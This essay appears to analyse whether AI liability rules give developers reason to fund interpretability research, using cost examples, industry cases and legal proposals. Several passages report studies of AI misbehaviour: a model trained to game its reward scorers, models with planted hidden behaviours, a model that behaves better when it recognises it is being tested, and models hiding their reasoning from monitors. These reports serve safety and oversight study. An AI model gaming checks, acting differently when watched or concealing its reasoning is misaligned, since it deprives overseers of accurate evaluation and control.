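| Reason | Examples | Main kind of value |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging and training | Goodfire's work on made-up answers and on OpenAI's training runs | Product and prevention |
| Scientific discovery | Alzheimer's biomarkers, concepts from Evo 2 | Product |
| Safety and security | Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, OpenAI's talks after the breaches | Prevention, plus avoiding harm that no court would make the developer pay for |
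| Regulation | Explanations for mortgage decisions | Product, because the developer can sell to more customers |
| Reputation | OpenAI's embedded assessments, after Altman's public promise | Product |
| Legal exposure | No clear example | Prevention and evidence |

Regulation and reputation are hard to separate in OpenAI's case. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, but he also says nobody was forcing the company to do this.

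Goodfire's two funding announcements do not mention liability for injuries, and Amodei does not give it as a reason in his essay. His mortgage example is the closest any of these buyers comes to a legal reason, and it involves a rule that resembles the developer-must-explain baseline. The example fits the argument, since at least one developer sees a market for explanations where the law requires them. But it does not show that abolishing such a rule would reduce Anthropic's research, because Amodei's main reason was safety.

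#### Why the silence is weak evidence

A developer has good reasons not to mention lawsuits even if they influence its budget. If OpenAI announced that it was funding interpretability to reduce damages for bad medical advice, Winters's lawyers would quote the announcement as evidence that the company had foreseen the harm. For similar reasons, the lawyers in the cybersecurity interviews wanted investigators to write as little as possible. Besides, developers announce funding to attract customers, investors and staff.

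Companies would also rarely identify the value of prevention explicitly. An engineer who makes a model give less false medical reassurance will describe the work as debugging or safety. The company's finance department may have estimated the savings in settlements, but it has no reason to publish the estimate.

Sellers' silence about lawsuits is somewhat better evidence. A company that sells interpretability tools wants to mention every reason to buy them, and it does not incriminate itself by saying they would help in court. Makers of security software routinely advertise that their products help customers comply with the law. If many developers wanted mechanistic explanations to use in lawsuits, Goodfire would probably offer them for that purpose. Resect's talk of audits and accountability suggests some demand for evidence, but an audit may require only good records.

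#### Which projects the law could decide

Legal value can decide whether a company funds a particular project, even if it is a small part of the total. Suppose research on the medical chatbot's hidden flaw is worth $4 million to the developer because it improves the product. Under strict liability, the law adds $7 million of prevention value. Under a rebuttable presumption that accepts explanations, it adds another $2.5 million of evidence value. If injured users must prove the mechanism and the research stays private, the law adds nothing.

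The research is therefore worth $11 million under strict liability, $13.5 million under the rebuttable presumption and $4 million if claimants must explain. If it costs $12 million, the developer funds it only under the rebuttable presumption. If it costs $10 million, the developer also funds it under strict liability, but not if claimants must explain. So the effect of strict liability on whether the research is funded again depends on the rule it is compared with, and this time also on the price of the research.

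A general tool for debugging models might cost $20 million to develop and be worth $100 million as a product, so the developer would fund it under all three rules. Most of the money Goodfire has raised seems to be for this kind of work, which is evidence against the fourth premise as a claim about total spending. The premise is more plausible for research into why a particular kind of injury happens, which is a smaller part of the field but matters most to courts.

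### What else the money could buy

Testing and monitoring compete with interpretability for the money a developer spends on preventing accidents, even when the developer pays for all the harm it causes. In the chatbot example, a free test caught most flaws, which left interpretability with only $1.4 million of prevention value. Insurance underwriters also ask mainly about tests and safeguards.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that a model trained to work on long tasks had misbehaved during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model, then built new tests, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It could do most of this by studying the model's behavior, although its leaders were talking to Goodfire, an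 interpretability company, that same summer.

#### Comparisons of what each method finds

Researchers can make a more direct comparison by hiding a problem in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. This suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

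A larger experiment was less favourable to interpretability. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and analysed the replies. The researchers had planted these behaviours, so the results may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident. Still, a developer could reasonably spend additional money on better prompts instead of interpretability.

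#### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of a comparison with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. The team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to label. In March 2025 it published a test of whether these features helped to detect harmful requests. A linear probe, which learns to recognise one pattern of internal activity from labelled examples, worked better, especially on kinds of requests that were not in its training data.

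In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his teammates extended this into a general policy. They would spend less effort on trying to reverse-engineer models completely and more on safety problems where they could measure progress, and they would try the simplest method first. Google has since used probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models.

A probe can warn a developer that a user may be planning a cyberattack, but it does not explain how the model will produce its answer. It can therefore help prevent harm, but it provides little of the evidence that a mechanistic explanation would. DeepMind's researchers moved toward such tools because of their results and did not mention liability. If other companies do the same, they could produce fewer mechanistic explanations even as their interpretability budgets grow, and the courts would not be the cause.

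#### Where testing falls short

Interpretability can help show when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, which is difficult to establish from its answers alone. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns associated with the model recognising that a situation was artificial. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in certain tests, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the tests.

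Interpretability researchers can also find problems that nobody thought to test for. Goodfire studied Olmo 3, a language model from Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes its models' training data. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. This training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to answer harmful requests, for example when users presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to examples whose preferred answer complied with such a request. It also found a change that no developer would have thought to test for: the training had made Olmo more likely to write comic stories in which a character's flatulence kills the fish in a pond.

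This kind of tracing could be very useful to Winters. If OpenAI's training data contained many preferred answers that reassured sick users, his lawyers could argue that OpenAI should have removed those answers. The lawyers would not need to know which internal parts of the model had learned to give such answers, so an explanation based on training data could replace a mechanistic one in many lawsuits.

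Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning that the models write before answering. This is cheap and requires little knowledge of a model's internals, but it may be getting less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning, and are better able to control what they reveal when they do write it. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace this kind of monitoring yet.

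In May, the institute's researchers had already examined how AI systems might become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an accident. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit groups. If the cheaper methods get worse at these tasks, interpretability becomes more valuable to developers even if the law doesn't change. Its value will rise only a little if interpretability gets worse too, for instance because existing tools can't handle the way newer models compute.

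### How much of a model anyone can explain

In the autumn of 2026, interpretability researchers argued publicly about how close they were to understanding large models. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped develop methods for studying individual neurons at OpenAI, published a 26,000-word blog post arguing that models might be much easier to understand than his colleagues thought. Researchers had long worried that many neurons, the small units of computation in a neural network, respond to unrelated things. Cammarata returned to Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, and looked at a neuron that responded to both cars and cats. He concluded that it was detecting a V shape common to both.

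Other researchers were less impressed, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports their objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire, so the disputed work may have been part of what OpenAI was thinking of buying.

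Goodfire has since published results on language models. In one experiment, its researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activity in a model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons had a single identifiable function, and that automatically written descriptions could predict when a neuron would be active. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but objected that such results depend on the texts the researchers use. A description that fits ordinary text may fail on gibberish, deliberate attempts to trick the model, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

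This objection matters for liability because injuries often happen in unusual conversations. Winters had been discussing his illness with ChatGPT for months, and an explanation that works for short medical questions might not apply to his conversations. testingthewaters suggests checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt. A court could use a similar test, since it already has the chat logs and needs an explanation only if it adds something to the logs.

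The dispute also makes mechanistic explanations less valuable as evidence today. A developer that used one to rebut a presumption would have to expect the other side to call an expert like Hilton. If explanations are this easy to attack, developers currently lose little when courts do without them. They would lose more if the methods became reliable, and a company that invests in interpretability for the long term may care more about how courts will treat explanations in ten years than now.

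### Findings that competitors can use

Publishing interpretability research helps companies that did not pay for it. For example, Goodfire's method for tracing Olmo's behaviour is public, so any developer with similar training data could try it. Likewise, none of the five developers with similar medical chatbots would pay $10 million on its own for research that saved each of them $7 million.

Changing the liability rule does not solve this problem. Let v be what the research saves one developer, n the number of developers that can use it, and c its cost. A developer acting alone funds the research if

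v > c

but the research is worthwhile for the group if

n × v > c

A stricter rule may increase v, but a developer that funds a project still receives only one share of the benefit. Under a rebuttable presumption that accepts explanations, v is $9.5 million in the example, so the $10 million project still goes unfunded. Under the developer-must-explain baseline, v is $12 million, so a single developer would fund that project but not a $15 million one.

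Higher damages increase a company's incentive to fund the research only up to a point. Suppose that courts make a strictly liable developer pay five times the harm it causes, because five companies could use its research. Without the research, the developer would expect to pay 0.2 × $250 million = $50 million if it released the chatbot as it was, so it would retrain the chatbot as a precaution for $15 million. With the research, it would retrain only if it found the flaw, at an average cost of $3 million. The research is therefore worth $12 million to the developer, and raising the damages further would not increase this, because the developer can always retrain without doing any research. No single company would fund a $15 million project, even if it could save the five companies at least $35 million in total.

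The problem is worse if competitors gain customers from the research. A developer that publishes a way to halve the number of answers a model makes up loses part of its lead over competitors that adopt it, so the research is worth less to that developer than its own savings. Keeping it secret would protect the lead but leave the competitors' users at risk. It would also make the method harder for outsiders to check, which matters if the developer wants a court or an insurer to believe its results.

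Companies still publish some interpretability research. Publication attracts researchers who want credit, and it can bring customers to companies such as Goodfire. Some developers also care about safety beyond what it earns them. But these motives give companies more reason to fund impressive methods and discoveries than the dull, repeated checks that would show how often an explanation is wrong. Outsiders also have difficulty running such checks on commercial models. Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers who studied Olmo, said his team did not have to guess which part of the training had caused an effect, because Ai2 had made every stage reproducible. Commercial developers have little reason to reveal as much about their own models.

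A specialist supplier can solve part of the problem by selling the same research to several developers. If Goodfire could charge each of the five developers $3 million for finding the flaw, it would collect $15 million for research that cost $10 million, and each developer would still save $4 million. This works best for tools and services that customers cannot easily copy. Once Goodfire publishes the main idea, a large developer may prefer to build its own version.

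Selling to everyone also requires the supplier to stay independent. Anthropic helped fund Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire's researchers are now helping OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rival, debug its training runs. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it could have kept the company's next method to itself, and other developers would have had to pay to repeat the research or go without the method.

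## Liability rules that would reward explanation

Selling the same findings to every developer is one way to recover more of the value of research. Courts and legislatures could also try to make each developer willing to pay more for those findings. Several scholars have proposed rules that would let injured people win their cases without explaining a model but still give developers a reason to understand it.

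Two hard cases are useful for testing these rules. In one, the developer of the medical chatbot gives the court a persuasive but false explanation. It says that the false reassurance came from a component that responds to anxious users, and that it has removed the component. The actual cause is the chatbot's lack of medical knowledge, so the chatbot will keep giving the same bad advice.

Suppose a developer must choose between an opaque model that misses 20 out of 1,000 medical emergencies and a more explainable one that misses 50. Each missed emergency causes $1 million of harm. A rule that pushes the developer towards the explainable model may injure 30 more people per 1,000 emergencies.

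### Lower damages for developers that can explain

The most direct proposal is a discount. *Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025), a presentation at the International Conference on Public Policy in Thailand, uses game theory to look for the best liability rule for risks that developers cannot fully remove. These include models making things up and specification gaming, in which a model follows the letter of its instructions but not their purpose. An earlier version, *Optimal AI Liability for Unavoidable Risks* (2025), was a poster at an AI safety conference in Tokyo.

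Under the proposed rule, a developer would face less liability the more explainable it showed its model to be. To decide whether a harm was unavoidable or came from a deficient design, courts would use results from benchmarks that the industry develops and updates.

Suppose the chatbot with the hidden flaw also causes $10 million of harm through made-up answers that nobody knows how to prevent. Under strict liability, the developer pays that $10 million whether or not it does the research, so the research is still worth $7 million to it. If demonstrating explainability halves the developer's liability for the unavoidable harm, the research is worth $12 million. But the extra $5 million comes out of the injured users' compensation. A public fund could make up their loss, but taxpayers or other developers would then pay for the discount.

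The rule also depends on courts being able to tell which harm was unavoidable. If they cannot, and apply the discount to all harm, they may remove the reason to fix the flaw. Let s be the share of the harm that an explainable developer still has to pay. Once it finds the flaw, it retrains the chatbot only if

s × $50 million > $15 million

so s must be above 30%. If s is 20%, the developer leaves the flaw in place and expects to pay $4 million for both kinds of harm, instead of $20 million without the research. The research is then worth $16 million to a developer that has made nobody safer.

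A false explanation could earn the same discount if it scored well on the benchmarks, and the companies that would gain from easy benchmarks would help to write them. A large discount would also give a developer a financial reason to choose the explainable model even though it injures more people. The developer would owe $20 million in damages for the opaque model, but only about $17 million for the explainable one if it paid a third of the harm. The explainable model saves the developer money whenever s, the share of the harm it pays, is below 40%.

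### Damages for making a case harder to prove

Porat and Stein (1997), in *Liability for Uncertainty*, propose a different rule, under which a party is liable for negligently making someone else's case harder to prove, a harm they call evidential damage. If the defendant caused the damage, the court could shift the burden of proof to the defendant or award the claimant money for the lost chance of winning. If a third party caused it, the claimant could sue that party for money.

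In one of Porat and Stein's examples, doctors negligently delay an operation, which reduces the patient's chance of recovery from 75% to 25%. He does not recover, and nobody can tell whether he would have done so with prompt surgery. Out of 100 patients with the same delay, 75 would not recover, 50 of them because of the delay. Porat and Stein would therefore award him 50/75, or about 67%, of his loss.

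A defendant can cause evidential damage without destroying evidence. In a 1970 California case, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. The court required the motel to disprove causation, partly because a lifeguard could have established how they drowned. In an Israeli case, a court believed a patient's account of his symptoms partly because his doctor had kept poor records.

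#### Whether an opaque model would count

On this reasoning, releasing an opaque model might count as evidential damage, because the developer has chosen a product whose failures its users cannot investigate. But the opacity must reduce the claimant's chance of winning, and Winters can argue much of his case from his chat logs. The developer must also have been negligent. If nobody can build an equally good model that is easier to explain, releasing the opaque one is hard to call careless. Negligence would be much easier to show if the developer kept no logs, or deleted a retired model before the claimant's experts could test it.

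Opacity does more damage to Bathaee's investment fund, which cannot prove that its AI relied on a company's lie. Porat and Stein's rule might let the fund sue the AI's developer for the lost fraud claim. When nobody can predict what missing evidence would have shown, Porat and Stein assume it was equally likely to have favoured either side, so a fund that lost $10 million could ask for $5 million. The developer would reply that the fund chose to trade with an opaque AI. This reply is strong because the rule gives nothing to victims who could have prevented the evidential damage at the lowest cost.

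#### What the rule would encourage

Safety can be more profitable when harm can be traced to its source. Porat and Stein imagine five drug makers that share liability equally, at $40 per unit each, because nobody can tell whose pills injured whom. One of them could spend $5 per unit to halve the harm from its own pills, but its liability would fall by only $4 because the $20 saving would be split among all five. If it could prove which pills were its own, it would save the full $20.

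AI developers could face the same problem when several companies' agents work on one task. A developer that could show what its own agent had contributed would have more reason to make that agent safe. But server logs might be enough to show this, and the rule creates little demand for anything deeper. Porat and Stein say in a footnote that manufacturers would only need to estimate the probability that their products cause harm. For example, if radiation from a factory raised the number of cancer cases nearby from 75 to 100 a year, the factory would pay each patient a quarter of the loss, without having to find out how any particular cancer began.

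Their rule handles the choice between the two models well. A court would weigh the burden of providing better evidence, and 30 more injuries is a very heavy burden, so the developer could keep the more accurate model. The rule could also cover a false explanation, if somebody discovered that it was false, because Porat and Stein include conduct that confuses a case by adding information.

Courts apply parts of this idea, mostly when someone has destroyed evidence or failed to keep required records. Stein was still calling for a systematic remedy in *Evidential Damage* (2014), 17 years after the original article.

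### Liability for not investigating

In 1997, Margaret Berger, an American scholar of evidence law, proposed making companies liable for the failure itself when they did not adequately test a toxic product or disclose its hazards, subject to several defences. People who blamed the product for their injuries would no longer have to prove that it could cause such injuries (summarised in Berger and Twerski, 2005, *Uncertainty and Informed Choice*).

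Such a rule would help with harms that claimants cannot trace, such as a chatbot that slowly makes some of its users more isolated. The developer would be safer with a study of the problem than without one, which is not the case under ordinary rules. But a court might accept user surveys and ordinary tests as an adequate investigation, so the rule would benefit interpretability only if courts came to expect interpretability work from careful developers.

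Berger's rule could also make companies pay for injuries they did not cause. For example, the courts might have upheld the Texas award against the maker of the morning-sickness drug Bendectin if they had found the company's testing inadequate.

Berger and Twerski's later proposal is narrower. It would compensate patients for losing the chance to make an informed choice, and not for the full injury. It would apply only if:

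- nobody has resolved whether the drug caused the harm, and probably nobody will
- the drug is for comfort or lifestyle and does not treat a disease
- the patient would almost certainly have refused it if she had known about the risk
- the company knew about the risk, or should have discovered it through reasonable testing, and did not disclose it

A similar rule for AI would suit a companion chatbot better than one that gives medical advice. A developer could often comply by adding a warning, which is much cheaper than finding out why its chatbot isolates people. Companies might also warn about so many uncertain risks that users would stop reading the warnings.

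Neither version gives a developer a reason to prefer the less accurate of the two models, since the developer can test either one and disclose its risks. False explanations are harder to deal with, because a long report that reaches the wrong conclusion can look like an adequate investigation. The court would therefore have to judge the quality of the research, even though it would no longer have to decide what caused the injury.

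American courts have not followed Berger. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* describes a broad consensus that claimants must still prove that a substance can cause the injury they allege.

### What doctors need from a model

Existing law may already reward explanations through the people who buy and use AI. In *Explainable AI under contract and tort law*, Hacker, Krestel and colleagues (2020) consider doctors who use AI to make diagnoses, mainly under German and American law. They argue that if two models perform equally well, the doctor must choose the explainable one, because its reasons help her notice mistakes. If the opaque model is more accurate, she has to weigh the mistakes it avoids against the mistakes she could catch only with an explanation.

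A hospital could test which of the two models is safer by counting the mistakes its doctors catch. If doctors catch none of the opaque model's 20 mistakes, the explainable model is safer only if they catch more than 30 of its 50. If they catch five of the opaque model's mistakes from general medical knowledge, they must catch more than 35 of the explainable model's. Patients who consult a chatbot without a doctor to question its reasons, as Winters did with ChatGPT, would probably catch far fewer.

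Hacker and colleagues think that doctors are sometimes allowed to use an opaque model but will rarely have a duty to. Such a duty would arise for a model with exceptionally good results, such as one that detects more than 95% of cases of a disease. If a doctor disagreed with the model, a panel of specialists could review the case. The legal advantage of explainable models may therefore shrink as opaque ones improve.

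They find a similar incentive in company takeovers. German and American courts give managers wide discretion over business decisions but check whether the managers gathered enough information first. Managers also have to justify a takeover to others in the company, which is easier if they can explain the model's valuation.

This demand is for explanations that a doctor or manager can use, which need not be mechanistic. Knowing which parts of a scan influenced a diagnosis may be enough. But a false explanation can do harm by persuading a doctor to abandon a correct objection to the model's diagnosis. The doctor would not be negligent unless the model's mistake should have been obvious to a professional, so the patient might have to sue the developer instead.

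Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, proposes stronger incentives for explainability, including rules that link it to presumptions of fault and causality. But he would make developers strictly liable for high-risk systems that should not harm anyone, such as medical AI and self-driving cars. He would use rebuttable presumptions for systems such as credit scoring, where even a good model must reject some people. Explanations would be less useful as evidence in the strict liability cases than in disputes over credit scoring.

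### Paying for understanding outside the courtroom

A developer may learn something from an accident that would help its competitors, but writing it down could help the next person who sues the developer. Trout and colleagues recommend that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents, based on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots can report their own mistakes. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly, unless there was an accident or a crime.

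AI developers would need protection from claimants as well as regulators. A law could bar claimants from using a developer's report to the database but still give them access to the underlying facts. OpenAI could then report what it had learned from a case like Winters's without giving the report to his lawyers, who could still demand the logs and test results. If the law protected the facts too, developers could keep their most damaging evidence from claimants by including it in a report.

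Anonymity would be hard to maintain because three companies supply most of the models that businesses use. The database would also make sharing findings less risky but provide no money to produce them. Still, it handles the hard cases fairly well, because a developer has less to gain from a false explanation that it can't use in court, and the database does not affect which model the developer releases.

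Trout and colleagues cite as a precedent the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used them to improve practice, helping to reduce deaths sharply. Its success supports sharing data about incidents, but it depended on finding patterns across many cases, and AI developers could do much of that with chat logs, without interpretability research.

Governments or an industry body could also directly fund the interpretability research that no developer will pay for alone. Trout and colleagues suggest modelling such a body on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers pay to crash-test vehicles.

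Public money could be wasted if it replaced research that companies would have funded anyway, such as general debugging tools. Publicly funded researchers would also need access to commercial models. If a flat levy on developers paid for the work, developers would have to remain liable as well, whereas the vaccine tax largely replaced manufacturers' liability.

Public researchers aren't trying to win a lawsuit, so they don't have that reason to give a false explanation, though they may exaggerate their results to keep their grants. They can also try to explain the more accurate model, so nobody has to give it up.

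### Who would check an explanation

Any rule that rewards explanations needs someone to recognise the bad ones. According to O'Shaughnessy, data scientists often use several explanation methods and have no reliable way to choose between them when the results conflict. They tend to prefer a method that seems more consistent, has a better theoretical basis, is newer or fits their intuition. Researchers have proposed ways to score explanations, but the scores measure different things and can also conflict.

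US credit law requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to accurately describe the factors it considered and to include every principal one. But the official commentary accepts various methods of identifying those reasons, so two acceptable methods might give different reasons for the same refusal.

The Federal Reserve's guidance for banks put more emphasis on who checks their models, calling for "effective challenge" by independent people with enough expertise and influence to force changes. A developer that checks its own explanations has a conflict of interest, especially if a good result would reduce the damages it has to pay.

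American federal courts already have a test for expert evidence, which comes from another Bendectin case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). Under this test, a judge must decide whether the expert's method is reliable. Berger and Twerski list the factors: whether researchers have tested the method and published it after peer review, how often it is wrong, whether there are standards for using it, and whether other scientists accept it.

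Interpretability experts would find it hard to give an error rate for a large commercial model. Researchers could estimate one by planting known flaws in models, as they did for AuditBench, and counting how often a method identifies the right cause. The court should also want a test on the model in dispute. If the developer blames a particular component, removing it should stop the dangerous answers in new conversations without changing much else. The false explanation about anxious users would fail this test, because the chatbot would still give bad advice after the component was removed.

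Judges would need help with this. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court, Judge Alex Kozinski described himself and his colleagues as "largely untrained in science". A court could appoint an expert, but she would need access to the model's internals, and the claimant's experts would need the same access to challenge her findings. Strict standards could also favour developers, who can afford the tests more easily than an injured user can.

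### Rewarding safety or understanding

Courts could avoid judging explanations by focusing on what models do. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends adding a malfunction doctrine to negligence law, like the existing one for products. He would also let people sue over some economic and emotional injuries if a model behaved much like a person committing a serious wrong. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine how a system pursues goals, makes predictions and guards against harm, and treat the findings as substitutes for evidence of intent, foresight and care.

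The economic case for this approach is that a developer usually knows better than a judge how to prevent accidents. A developer that pays for the harm it causes can compare interpretability with testing and choose whichever prevents more harm for the money. It would choose the model that misses 20 emergencies over the one that misses 50. It would have no reason to offer a false explanation, because doing so would not reduce the damages it owes.

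But this only works for benefits that the developer receives, and its research may help regulators and the people who build later models as much as it helps competitors. Liability also gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent harms too large for them to pay for, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that the worst AI disasters might leave no working courts to sue in.

An article in Noema argues that courts should treat creating powerful systems "that we do not understand" as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. This might encourage interpretability because developers would have to pay for more accidents, and because they might escape the rule if they understood their systems well enough. But a court would again have to judge explanations to decide whether they did.

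The wider benefits of understanding AI models are a good reason to fund interpretability research, but lowering damages for developers who explain their models is a poor way to fund it. Lower damages reward a developer for explanations that help it in its own cases, while other people benefit mainly from findings they can check and use. Strict liability combined with public funding for published research would avoid that problem and leave judges with fewer explanations to assess.

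A duty to preserve evidence would also help. If developers had to keep logs for a reasonable time and a working copy of each model they retired, claimants' experts could test the version that caused an injury. Researchers could also study it years later with better methods. The logs would need strong privacy protection, since many would contain conversations as personal as Winters's.
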